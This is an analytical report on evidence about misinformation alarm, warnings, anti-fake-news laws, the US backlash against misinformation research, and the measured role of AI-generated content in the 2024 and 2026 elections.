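Jungherr and Rauchfleisch came close to testing whether missing context makes people more afraid. In May 2022 they randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to three groups. One group read an article about the dangers of disinformation, another read an article that also included evidence of its limited reach and effects, and the control group read nothing. The control group rated the problem 5.6 out of 7 on average. Readers of the alarming article rated it 0.17 points higher, and readers of the balanced article rated it 0.81 points lower.

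Context therefore changed opinion nearly five times as much as alarm did, probably because most people had already heard the alarm many times. The result fits the idea that years of reporting counts without totals for comparison had raised public fear. But participants gave their ratings right after reading, so some may have just repeated what they had read.

*Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a more recent survey, about the 2024 American presidential election, in which four out of five respondents had some worry about AI's role in election misinformation. Those who followed more news about AI worried more, though worried people may also seek out such news.

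The psychologist Amy Orben has proposed a broader explanation, which she calls the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics. A new medium alarms the public, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology, and by the time they have results, the public is worrying about the next one. In this account, researchers choose what to study in response to the panic, and their interest then makes the panic look better founded.

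Altay and colleagues give the example of Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Newspapers reported mass hysteria, and in 1940 the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that a million Americans had believed in the invasion. The historian Brad Schwartz later concluded that few people had listened and even fewer had believed it.

Orben's account draws on historical cases, and a list of past panics leaves out alarms that proved right, such as the alarm over CFCs. The survey evidence is mixed. Altay and Acerbi found that the correlation between dislike of new technology and worry about misinformation was 0.16 in Britain and 0.01 in the United States.

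### What warnings did to trust and belief

Warnings about misinformation can make people doubt things that are true. In autumn 2022, researchers tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants saw Facebook-style posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting false or biased news, or news reports about misinformation. They then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with a control group's.

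In the United States, fact-checks lowered belief in the false statements by 0.35 to 0.37 points, and most of the other posts lowered it by less. But four of the six kinds of post also lowered belief in the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland four of the six also did this, by 0.13 to 0.16 points, while in Hong Kong no effect was statistically significant. Trust in institutions hardly changed anywhere.

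Whether it is worth making people doubt some true stories in order to make them doubt false ones depends on how much of the news is false. American fact-checks that emphasised who had made the claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. If readers' belief in every story they saw fell by these amounts, the fact-check would do more good than harm only if at least 23 per cent of the stories were false. That is about four times the share of news that came from untrustworthy sites in 2016.

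The calculation treats doubting a true story as exactly as bad as believing a false one, which is debatable. The loss of belief in true stories may also be avoidable. In the United States, fact-checks that focused on the claim reduced false beliefs just as much, without significantly lowering belief in true statements. In Poland, however, fact-checks focused on the claim lowered belief in true statements, while those focused on the speaker did not.

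Warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered videos, images or audio of a person, seem to have a similar side effect. Altay and Acerbi cite experiments by Ternovski and colleagues in which alarming accounts of deepfakes made people more sceptical of real videos as well as fake ones. In another experiment they cite, reading what politicians and journalists say about fake news reduced people's trust in the media and their belief in true news. *Disinformation are we overestimating ourselves*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reviews studies like these and recommends that warnings also mention disinformation's limited reach.

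Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also measured whether their two articles changed people's views on democracy and free speech. The table shows how much each group's views differed from the control group's, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Attitude | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Support for restricting speech online | +0.19 | +0.02 |
| Satisfaction with American democracy | −0.19 | 0.00 |
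| Accepting election results even if the winners used false claims | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Support for free debate | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Exempting politicians and news organisations from moderation | −0.16 | −0.05 |

Only the first two changes among readers of the alarming article were statistically significant, and only barely. Because six attitudes were tested, neither change would remain significant after a strict correction for chance. Other experiments had mixed results on satisfaction with democracy. Messages about online misinformation lowered it in one experiment, while early results from another show no effect from either alarming or balanced accounts. The evidence that alarm increases support for restricting speech is suggestive, and the effect of a single article is small.

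Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect such effects to build up with repeated warnings. Ecker's group makes the same argument about misinformation, and the argument has the same weakness in both cases. When researchers questioned the Americans in the three-country experiment again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the fall in false beliefs. Anyone who thinks the effects of fake news fade should expect the effects of a warning to fade too, unless people keep hearing it, as most people probably have since 2016.

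Support for removing false stories had limits even when alarm was high. In the 2018 Gallup survey, 72 per cent of Americans said it would concern them a great deal if internet companies labelled an accurate story as misinformation. Only 46 per cent said the same about a company failing to flag a made-up story.

Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI swaying elections also distracts people from AI-generated fake nudes, which abusers use to humiliate women in public life, and from older threats to elections such as voter intimidation and purges of the electoral roll. They don't measure how much attention these problems lost, and they accept that overreacting to AI may do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

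### The liar's dividend

If the public believes that fakes are everywhere, a guilty person can more easily claim that real evidence is fake, a benefit called the liar's dividend. *Higher-order misinformation* (Harris 2024) draws on the philosopher Regina Rini, who argues that deepfakes give people an easy reason to dismiss a recording that contradicts what they already think. They don't need to show that anybody has made a deepfake.

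The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians gain support by dismissing true stories as misinformation. They described real political scandals and then gave some participants an invented response in which the politician did this. The response raised support for the politician more than staying silent or apologising did. It worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video.

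The result for video is reassuring, but the experiments took place before convincing AI-generated video became easy to make, so people may trust video less now. The experiments tested what politicians gain from falsely calling reports fake, but not how much public warnings about misinformation add to that gain.

Accusations of misinformation can fail for a related reason. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's control group, Republicans agreed more strongly than other respondents that politicians who represent people like them are often falsely attacked for spreading misinformation, averaging 4.5 out of 7 against 3.3. Voters who believe this may discount correct accusations too.

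### Higher-order misinformation

Harris uses the term "higher-order misinformation" to mean misinformation about how common or influential misinformation is. Harris takes no position on whether the alarm after 2016 was exaggerated, but asks what harm it would have done if so.

Exaggerated reports of how many people hold a false belief could do harm by making the belief more credible. Suppose a newspaper reports that 45 per cent of Americans think fraud distorted the 2020 election, but many of them said so only to show loyalty to their party. People reasonably treat what others believe as some evidence of what is true, especially when the others are on their own side. A Trump voter who privately doubted the fraud story might therefore start to believe it, which would make the newspaper's figure more accurate.

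Survey answers can mislead in this way. Harris cites research in which people gave far fewer false answers when they had an incentive to be accurate, and a survey in which the people who said they had drunk bleach to fight Covid-19 also said they had died of a heart attack. But it is unclear how much a reported percentage would add to the influence of a party's leaders, since Trump voters had already heard the fraud claim from Trump.

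The other harm is that people stop listening to opponents they think have been duped. Harris imagines a town arguing over whether to close its schools during an epidemic. Some opponents of closure worry about children's education, while others say the plan is an elite plot. The plot claim gets most of the press coverage, so supporters conclude that the whole opposition rests on a conspiracy theory and never consider the serious objections.

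This second argument seems stronger, because it depends only on people having a false impression of why others disagree. Altay and Acerbi cite a survey in which Americans who thought misinformation affected others more than themselves were more likely to be dissatisfied with the country's electoral democracy. But the alarming article in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment did not make people significantly less willing to accept election results or free debate. Harris argues that both harms can occur but reports no experiment that measured either.

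Playing down misinformation can also mislead people. Harris warns that those who underestimate it may take opinions based on falsehoods too seriously, or wrongly assume that others don't mean what they say.

Researchers who challenge the alarm can also get the numbers wrong. In *Examining Media Coverage of Misinformation*, Gardiner criticises journalists for leaving out context but writes that fake news makes up about 0.1 per cent of a typical person's news diet. That figure is a share of the whole media diet, not just news. Altay and colleagues put news at 14 per cent of that diet and misinformation at 0.15 per cent, so misinformation is about 1 per cent of the news, or about ten times Gardiner's figure.

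Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, also favour a broad definition. They say the effects would look much larger, and could include radicalisation, if researchers counted highly partisan material from mainstream and alternative outlets. They describe Budak and colleagues' paper as a measurement of "click-bait", which is unfair to a review of more than 150 articles. But the Facebook vaccine estimates support their general point, since most of the estimated damage came from stories that fact-checkers had not flagged.

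Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw argue that researchers should ask when, how and among whom misinformation shapes public opinion, rather than whether it does. They give the example of immigrant communities targeted by influence operations from both their old and new countries. These operations often mix falsehoods with verifiable facts. A national average would hide harm to such a group. Local studies are the right way to find that harm, but a government dividing its budget between misinformation and other dangers also needs a way to compare their size.

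## How laws, platforms and research funding responded

Many governments passed laws against false information online before researchers had measured how much of it their citizens saw. *Lawful but Awful* (Chesterman, 2025) surveyed the 193 members of the United Nations and found 45 such national laws in 2016 and 151 in 2023. The number of countries with at least one rose from 37 to 102. The survey counted laws broadly, including an American statute of 1996 that mainly protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

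Lim and Bradshaw (2023), in *Chilling Legislation*, searched for laws that mention fake news or false information and found 105 passed in 78 countries between 2011 and 2022. Countries passed 14 of them from 2011 to 2015 and 91 from 2016 to 2022. The yearly number reached 19 in 2018 and 36 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, then fell to four in 2022.

That timing fits the alarms over elections and Covid-19, but the order in which countries acted fits less well. If online falsehoods had been the main reason for the laws, countries with more people online should have passed them sooner, but Chesterman found a slight tendency the other way. The early laws came mostly from poorer and less free countries, though these correlations were also weak.

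### Five laws and the links they tried to break

Each of the best-known laws tries to block one step between a false post and a changed election or other public harm.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Link it tries to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's NetzDG (2017) | Social networks with more than 2 million users in Germany | Removing illegal posts soon after a complaint, and reporting on complaints | People see the post |
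| France's law on information manipulation (2018) | People who spread falsehoods on a mass scale by artificial means, and large platforms | Obeying a judge's order in the three months before a national vote, and disclosing who pays for political content | Many people see the post just before a vote |
| Singapore's POFMA (2019) | Anyone whose statement reaches the public in Singapore, platforms, internet providers | Showing a correction when a minister orders it | People believe the post |
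| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | Chiefly platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users, for content that is harmful but legal | Assessing and reducing risks to elections and public debate | Platform design shows the post to more people |
| US state deepfake laws (2019 onwards) | Mostly people who make or distribute campaign material | Usually a label, in a few states a ban | Voters believe the fake |

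The German law, NetzDG, was badly suited to fake news and made more sense as a law against threats and hate speech. It did not make any falsehood illegal that had been legal before, although the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019) has "Anti-Fake News" in its headline. It required networks to act on posts that already broke German criminal law, such as incitement or defamation, and to remove plainly unlawful ones within 24 hours. A story that the Pope had endorsed a candidate would have been lawful. Exposure to fake news in Germany also does not look high, going by the web-traffic study that covered it.

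Under NetzDG, networks faced fines of up to €50 million, but the best-known penalties had little to do with leaving false stories up. The law required networks to publish a report on complaints twice a year (Drabiniok 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*), and in July 2019 the authorities fined Facebook €2 million because its first report gave incomplete numbers. In October 2022 they fined the messaging service Telegram €5.125 million, but a court in Bonn overturned those fines because the authorities had addressed them to the wrong company (heise online, *Wrong recipient*). EU rules have since replaced most of NetzDG.

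France passed its law after false rumours and a leak of hacked emails had hit Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign. In the three months before a national vote, a judge can order a false claim off the internet within 48 hours. The claim must be plainly false, likely to distort the vote, and spread deliberately, on a mass scale and by automated or paid means. The electoral code sets a penalty of up to a year in prison and a fine of up to €75,000 for breaches of the platforms' disclosure duties. Lim and Bradshaw instead describe the fine as a penalty for individuals who spread falsehoods widely.

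The first case under France's fake news law came in May 2019, when two left-wing politicians asked a Paris court to remove a tweet in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said protesters had attacked a hospital. The judge refused because, although the tweet exaggerated, protesters had entered the hospital grounds and nobody had used bots or paid promotion to spread it. The law assumed that the danger came from obscure accounts flooding the internet late in a campaign, so it did not cover an exaggeration by a minister with a large following. There is little evidence that such floods have reached most French voters.

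Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, or POFMA, gives the government more power than the other four laws and has the fullest record of use. A minister who considers a factual statement false and thinks it is in the public interest to act can order the person who made it to attach a correction. The original post stays up. If the person refuses, the government can order the platform to show the correction or order internet providers to block the page. By 1 July 2026, ministers had issued 146 correction directions in 92 cases, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). They had never ordered anyone to stop communicating a statement, though the law allows it.

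Some of these orders dealt with the kind of falsehood people feared. *Five years of Pofma*, a review for *The Straits Times* (Goh, 2024), found that 44 of the first 163 orders concerned Covid-19, including a false claim that the virus had closed a railway station. But 11 orders concerned a controversy over state-owned bungalows that two ministers were renting, and officials issued 20 during the 2020 election campaign. A blogger, an opposition party leader, and the news site The Online Citizen together with its successor received 60 of the 163 orders.

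The concentration may arise because a few people produce most of the falsehoods, as a few accounts did on American Twitter, or because ministers pursue their most persistent critics. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, takes the first view and points out that The Online Citizen had received 25 correction directions in six years. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, because only the government can issue orders, so nobody can use POFMA to correct a minister.

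In 2021 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the act and ruled that the person who made a statement must show that an order against it is wrong. According to the Singapore Courts' summary, one of the orders in that case concerned an allegation that prison officers had instructions to kick a prisoner's neck if the rope broke during a hanging. A news site has little chance of proving what happens in an execution chamber. In March 2026 the authorities brought the first criminal charges under the act, against a government critic who had posted videos on TikTok, and in April they charged an activist who had not posted a correction about a death row case (CIVICUS Monitor, *Singapore*, 2026).

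POFMA's central assumption is that corrections reduce false belief. The evidence for this is fairly good in the short run, but in the three-country experiment on warnings, the effects on Americans wore off within a week. Singapore also issued its orders an average of 6.25 days after the post, although the most common gap was one day. In a survey of about 2,000 people on the 2020 election, 39 per cent were confident that rules like POFMA had reduced false information online.

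The EU's Digital Services Act depends less than the other responses on any theory of how people are persuaded. It does not define disinformation. The largest platforms must examine whether their services harm elections or public debate, reduce any risks they find, pay for outside audits and give researchers data. Companies that break the rules can face fines of up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In July 2025, the EU also brought its voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, which companies first signed in 2018, into the act's framework. X had left the code two years earlier.

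The assumption that platform design spreads falsehoods has mixed support, since the experiments on X's and Facebook's algorithms had conflicting results. Because the act asks companies to measure before they intervene, it could do some good even if the assumption is wrong. Its effect depends largely on whether the companies cooperate, and most did not give Science Feedback the sample it asked for. The first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers, not for false content.

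Calvet-Bademunt (2025) argues in *The AI Election Panic* that the duties to limit harm to "society as a whole" in the EU's AI Act, and similar duties in the Digital Services Act, are so vague that companies may remove lawful opinions to be safe. That is a reasonable worry, but the complaint counts that national regulators publish can't test it because they don't show which lawful posts companies removed. Germany's regulator, for example, received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, according to heise online's *DSA Report*.

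### Deepfake laws in the American states

According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), at least 29 American states had restricted AI in campaign advertising by June 2026, up from 19 in September 2024. Most require only a label on material that falsely shows a candidate doing or saying something. Many of the laws apply only in the 60 or 90 days before an election, and often only if the maker intended to harm a candidate.

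California went further and lost in court. In September 2024 its governor signed one law against distributing deceptive election deepfakes and another requiring large platforms to block or label them. A man who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement sued, and within weeks a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law, writing that it acted "as a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws. He ruled that the platform law conflicted with the 1996 federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and that the distribution law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

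Under the rulings, even if deepfakes mislead voters, a state that wants to ban some political speech must show that a milder measure, such as letting the candidate reply, would not be enough. Calvet-Bademunt argues that AI content had little effect on the 2024 elections and that the laws were not the reason, because the EU's rules were not yet in force and many states had none. But 19 states did have such laws by then, so the argument holds for the other states but does not show whether the laws had an effect in those 19. Comparing the states with and without laws would be a better test.

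Labels are easier to defend in court, but they may have the same side effect as other warnings. When researchers for the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation added AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos, voters trusted the labeled videos less. A campaign that labels a harmless use of AI might therefore lose credibility that a campaign ignoring the law would keep.

### Alarm as a reason and alarm as an excuse

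Most of the European and American laws seem to be sincere responses to the alarm. They put the heaviest duties on companies and campaigns, and left courts or regulators to settle disputes. Elsewhere, many governments seem to have used the alarm to justify powers they already wanted.

Malaysia is the clearest case. Prime Minister Najib Razak dismissed corruption accusations against him as fake news. Shortly before the 2018 general election, his government passed an Anti-Fake News Act, citing proposals in France, Germany and Britain (Bradshaw, Lim and Haque, *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws*, 2025). Najib lost the election, and parliament repealed the act in 2019. Kyrgyzstan cited the French and German laws in support of its own, and Turkish officials compared their law to Germany's NetzDG.

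Bradshaw and colleagues sorted the laws of 80 countries by type of government. Of the 66 cases in which a country had made false information punishable by prison, 45 were in autocracies, including those that hold elections, and five were in liberal democracies. In liberal democracies, the threat of prison or fines fell mainly on company executives and on people who knowingly interfered in elections for a foreign government, while in autocracies it often fell on journalists and ordinary users.

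Singapore's POFMA falls somewhere between the two groups. Bradshaw and colleagues quote the media scholar Cherian George, who called it "an example of legislative opportunism". A parliamentary committee had cited Russian interference in the 2016 American election as a reason to legislate, though nobody had shown that such interference changed votes. But the government also used the law against real health rumours, and most orders under it add information without deleting any.

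At least eight governments had repealed their pandemic decrees on health misinformation by 2023, according to Chesterman's list, which suggests that some governments treated the emergency as temporary. Others kept their powers or added to them. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made it a crime to spread what the state calls false information about its army, and later about almost any government body.

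The most serious evidence of misuse comes from the Committee to Protect Journalists, which counts the journalists in prison on 1 December each year. Using its data, Lim and Bradshaw report that governments imprisoned 22 journalists on false-information charges between 2011 and 2015 (about 4 a year) and 225 between 2016 and 2022 (about 32 a year). Egypt alone held 19 in 2018.

The total of 225 probably overstates the number of people. It seems to add up the yearly counts, so a journalist who spent three years in prison would appear three times. *Misinformed about misinformation*, which Lim and Bradshaw also helped write, puts the number arrested or imprisoned since 2016 at more than 120. Even that lower number would be a large increase on the years before 2016.

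It is harder to say how many of these people would have stayed free without the new laws. In 2022, 39 of almost 400 imprisoned journalists, about a tenth, were held on false-information charges. A government that wants to silence a reporter usually has several other charges to choose from. Iran, for example, uses old defamation laws to jail journalists for spreading falsehoods. Reuters (2026) reports that 330 journalists were in prison worldwide on 1 December 2025, down from a record 384 a year earlier. The new laws probably increased the number of journalists in prison, but by less than the number of people charged under them.

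Counting prisoners also misses reporters who drop a story for fear of a fine or a trial. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (2024) reviewed 32 fake news laws and concluded that their wording did little to protect fact-based news and often made it possible for governments to control the press. Unclear definitions are a large part of the problem. Singapore's Media Literacy Council, which had no power to punish anybody, had to apologise in 2019 for listing satire as a kind of fake news.

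The Western alarm was not the main cause of these abuses. Governments in Africa and Asia had begun to legislate before 2016, and of the 57 studies that Bradshaw and colleagues reviewed, 25 mentioned governments' desire to control information as a reason for the laws, while nine mentioned Western influence. But Western leaders made such laws much easier to defend by calling fake news a threat to democracy.

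### What received less attention

Research grew even faster than legislation. A critical paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a count of about 100 academic articles a year on misinformation before 2011 and around 4,000 in 2021. Another search found 73 articles with "fake news" in the title before 2017 and 2,210 from 2017 to 2019. Academic publishing as a whole grew far less than forty-fold in those years.

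Critics say that much of this effort went to the wrong places, partly because researchers and lawmakers concentrated on anonymous accounts and fringe sites and paid less attention to politicians and television. The publication counts by Altay and colleagues support this criticism. The laws and platform rules show the same bias, even though the claim of fraud in the 2020 US election came from a president. The French judge did not order the removal of Castaner's tweet, POFMA does not apply to ministers in practice, and Meta's old fact-checking programme exempted politicians.

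Some of this neglect is justified, because few democracies want officials to decide which politicians are lying, and courts in the United States would strike down most attempts to give them that power. Researchers had less excuse, since a few teams managed to include television in their studies.

Another complaint is that these responses neglected the small minority who see most of the false content. Most of the laws punish whoever publishes a falsehood. In Lim and Bradshaw's data, 64 countries had laws with fines and 64 had laws with prison terms, while only 21 had administrative measures such as licensing or transparency rules. Penalties for publishing do little to stop people from seeking out such material. Researchers mostly measured average effects on ordinary volunteers. It is unclear what would help the heavy consumers, which may be one reason so few governments tried.

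The neglect of poorer countries is the easiest to document. Of the 78 countries with laws in Lim and Bradshaw's data, 57 are in Africa, Asia or the Middle East, while most research on exposure covers Western countries. So most of the countries that passed laws are in the regions with the least evidence. *Misinformed about misinformation* says that researchers struggle to fund work outside the West, though it gives no figures.

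Some of the clearest harm occurred in India, where mobs killed several people in 2018 after rumours spread on WhatsApp. The link between false posts and harm is clearer in these cases than in anything from the American election, and the violence required only a few hundred people in one place to believe a rumour. WhatsApp responded by limiting how often users could forward a message. Chesterman cites a study using data from India, Brazil and Indonesia, which found that such limits slow the spread of false messages but don't stop them in public groups. That benefit is modest, but delaying a rumour by a day may give a crowd time to disperse.

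### The swing back in the United States

In May 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the Biden administration, arguing that officials had pressed platforms to remove lawful posts about Covid-19 and elections. In July 2023 a federal judge barred much of the government from urging platforms to take down such posts, and an appeals court narrowed the order. The Supreme Court lifted the order in June 2024, by six votes to three, in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

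The majority held that the plaintiffs had no right to sue because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own rules, had led to the removal of their posts. Platforms had begun to restrict such content before many of the contacts with officials. The three dissenting judges thought at least one plaintiff had shown enough to sue. Because the majority did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully, it remained unclear how far officials may push a platform.

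Researchers came under similar pressure. In 2020, the Stanford Internet Observatory helped run a project that collected reports of false claims about voting and passed some of them to platforms. Critics said the project had censored 22 million tweets, but that was the number the researchers had collected to study how the claims spread. They had flagged about 3,000 tweets to Twitter. The critics had complained about exaggerated counts of misinformation, but their own count of censored tweets was about 7,000 times the number flagged.

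The Stanford Internet Observatory faced lawsuits and congressional demands for documents, and its leading researchers left. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling it. Stanford denied this and said that some of the work, including on child safety, would continue, but the observatory's election research ended.

The federal government then cut research funding. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump signed an order against what he called federal censorship. In April the National Science Foundation announced that it would end grants that no longer matched its priorities, including those for misinformation research and diversity programmes. It cancelled hundreds of grants, many on subjects other than misinformation. Meta had ended its American fact-checking partnerships by then.

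The government also cut its own defences against foreign interference. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had warned election officials about foreign threats since 2018, lost about 1,000 staff. The administration also cut $10 million from two of the agency's cybersecurity initiatives, one of which helped state and local election officials. CISA published a security plan for the November 2026 midterm elections only 40 days before the vote, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026). The plan did not mention any specific threat from Russia, China or Iran.

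By then, state officials had made other arrangements. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private tests of its systems, a service CISA used to provide. Maine's secretary of state called contact with the agency "sporadic and irregular". West Virginia's Republican secretary of state was less troubled, saying some help had continued throughout and the state had hired a former CISA adviser. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* that the cuts left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources.

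In October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation between the federal government, states and industry. *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a CNN report, based on interviews with nearly a dozen specialists, that the channels for passing on warnings were at their weakest since the 2016 vote. These are the impressions of people who worked with or depended on the old system and may be biased in its favor, but the staff cuts are documented.

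Much of the work CISA lost, such as testing whether hackers could enter a voter database, had nothing to do with speech. That work was never justified by the claim that fake news persuades voters, so the research finding low exposure to fake news gives no reason to cut it.

### Did exaggeration cause the backlash?

Some critics of the alarm think, with some justification, that its supporters brought the backlash on themselves. The Cato paper gives the example of Hamilton 68, an online dashboard whose creators said in 2017 that it tracked more than 600 Twitter accounts linked to Russian influence. Hundreds of news stories cited it. Twitter's own staff judged the accounts "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots", so journalists had been treating some ordinary Americans' opinions as foreign propaganda. Twitter did not make this finding public at the time.

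Platforms also made mistakes. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about the laptop of Joe Biden's son Hunter, and reversed the decision within days. Until May 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made. Both decisions treated an unsettled question as settled and became standard examples for people who wanted to end moderation altogether. Broad definitions of misinformation also made it easier to accuse researchers of policing opinion.

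The case that the backlash was political is stronger. The lawsuit behind *Murthy* began two years before Budak and colleagues published their review, and the plaintiffs complained that moderation silenced conservatives. The reach of fake news was barely at issue. Trump had also quarrelled with CISA much earlier, dismissing its first director, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs contradicted his claims of election fraud. The 2025 cuts fell on diversity programmes and much else that had never been justified by fear of fake news.

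Support for intervention grew among the wider public. The Cato paper cites a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which 55 per cent of Americans wanted the federal government to restrict false information online even if that limited freedom of information, up 16 points from five years earlier. Support should have been falling by then if exaggerating the harm had discredited the whole effort.

European politicians raised much the same alarm about fake news as American ones, and European researchers also found low exposure to it, but the EU strengthened its disinformation code in the same year that the US government cancelled grants for misinformation research. Exaggeration alone therefore doesn't produce a backlash on the American scale. The comparison is imperfect, because American law protects speech more strongly and no European leader of Trump's standing had lost an election and blamed fraud.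 Most likely the attack on American research would have come anyway, and the exaggerations gave critics better examples and left fewer people willing to defend the research.

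## The same fear applied to AI and elections, 2023 to 2026

Generative AI, software that makes text, images, sound or video on request, came into wide use in 2023, and the fear of online fake news from 2016 returned. *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (The Fulcrum, 2026) reports that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election", and that experts warned the technology could "flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud". *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) reports that six weeks before the presidential vote, more than half of Americans were very or extremely concerned that AI would spread misleading information.

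The worry continued after that election. FiftyPlusOne cites a March 2026 Marist poll in which 85 per cent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about that year's midterms. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that by September experts also expected voters to start doubting real footage, which makes the liar's dividend possible.

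### Production against distribution

The forecast repeated the five-link story of 2016, but with AI making the first link, producing false content, easier. AI clearly does that, and it may also make the content more convincing, but it is much less clear whether it helps anyone reach an audience.

In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that false posts were already easy to write. The hard part of an influence operation was getting them to people who didn't already agree with them, and AI did little to change that.

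The Russian operation of 2016 illustrates their point. If AI had let the Internet Research Agency write ten times as many Facebook posts, and each had reached as many people as the originals did, the average user would have seen one about every ten days instead of every three and a half months. Even this overstates the exposure, because posts compete for the same readers.

If producing fakes had been the limit on influence operations, exposure to fakes should have risen steeply as the tools improved. If distribution had been the limit, the number of fakes should have grown a lot, but exposure to them only a little.

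### Looking for AI fakes in 2024

In 2024, researchers found few cases of AI interference in elections. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, reported in May 2024 that 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023 showed signs of it. Its researchers later counted 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined.

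In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined cases that *Wired* had gathered from elections around the world. They saw no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For the deceptive ones, they estimated that making something similar without AI would usually have cost little. An impersonator can fake a politician's voice, and ordinary editing software can fake a photograph.

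Brennen and colleagues explain how hard it was to count cases. They asked American political consultants for their own AI material and received very little, perhaps because consultants knew that voters disliked it. Research assistants had to check the political ads in Meta's and Google's public archives by eye for a small grey line that read "digitally created", because they could not search the archives for that label. They found 71 examples, including a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice, a deepfake in an attack ad and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a chatbot. Most other trackers also held fewer than 100 cases. A Purdue University team that included posts by ordinary users had just under 500, going back to 2017.

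The counts of 71 and 78 include only fakes that somebody noticed. They leave out fakes in private messages, fakes that nobody recognised, and fakes in languages or local races that few journalists follow. Like the early alarm about fake news, they also measure only the first step toward harm, and a single fake can reach millions of people. Brennen's team concluded that the worst predictions had not come true, but that the data were too limited to call 2024 "the AI election that wasn't".

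Better evidence comes from comparing AI fakes with other falsehoods. Meta said in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1 per cent of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. AI's share of political misinformation alone would be higher, and the figure comes from Meta itself. Fact-checkers can also miss AI content, but they would have had to miss nearly all of it for the true share to be large. PolitiFact found that much of the viral material it checked was "cheap fakes", real footage deceptively edited without AI. Donald Trump also falsely described a real montage of his gaffes as AI-generated.

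Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the evidence for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025 and also found little sign that AI had much effect on election results. They argue that voters pay limited attention to politics, get much of their information from sources they already know, and are hard to sway with campaign messages of any kind. These reasons would apply to most new media. This argument is stronger than the case counts because it doesn't depend on having found every fake.

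### The 2026 midterms

PolitiFact reported in June 2026 that American campaigns had been wary of AI in 2024 because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public, but that this reluctance was fading. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports growth of more than 3,000-fold since the previous cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads.

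The 3,000-fold figure depends heavily on the 2024 total. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, gives that total as $50,000, an estimate from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising. The group described its tracking of AI ads as new in May 2026, so it probably made the 2024 estimate in retrospect, for a year when nobody was counting systematically. If the estimate missed $5 million, the growth would be about 37-fold. Spending certainly rose enormously, but the multiple is not very reliable.

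The 2026 total is also too low. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its staff followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watched for visible signs of AI. All three methods would miss an ad if the campaign had used AI to draft the script or tidy up a background. The staff had found 33 ads with about $20 million in spending by May, and at least 164 ads with just under $80 million by early September. Pro-Republican sponsors accounted for 83 per cent of the September spending, and ads with no disclaimer for 78 per cent.

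Still, Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that total ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion a few days before the vote, so the identified AI ads accounted for less than 3 per cent of it.

The figures for September work out to nearly half a million dollars per ad. Most of this was conventional advertising that known sponsors paid broadcasters, streaming services and websites to show, rather than anonymous fakes spreading by themselves. This fits the distribution argument fairly well, since AI had made the pictures cheap but the sponsors still had to pay to reach an audience.

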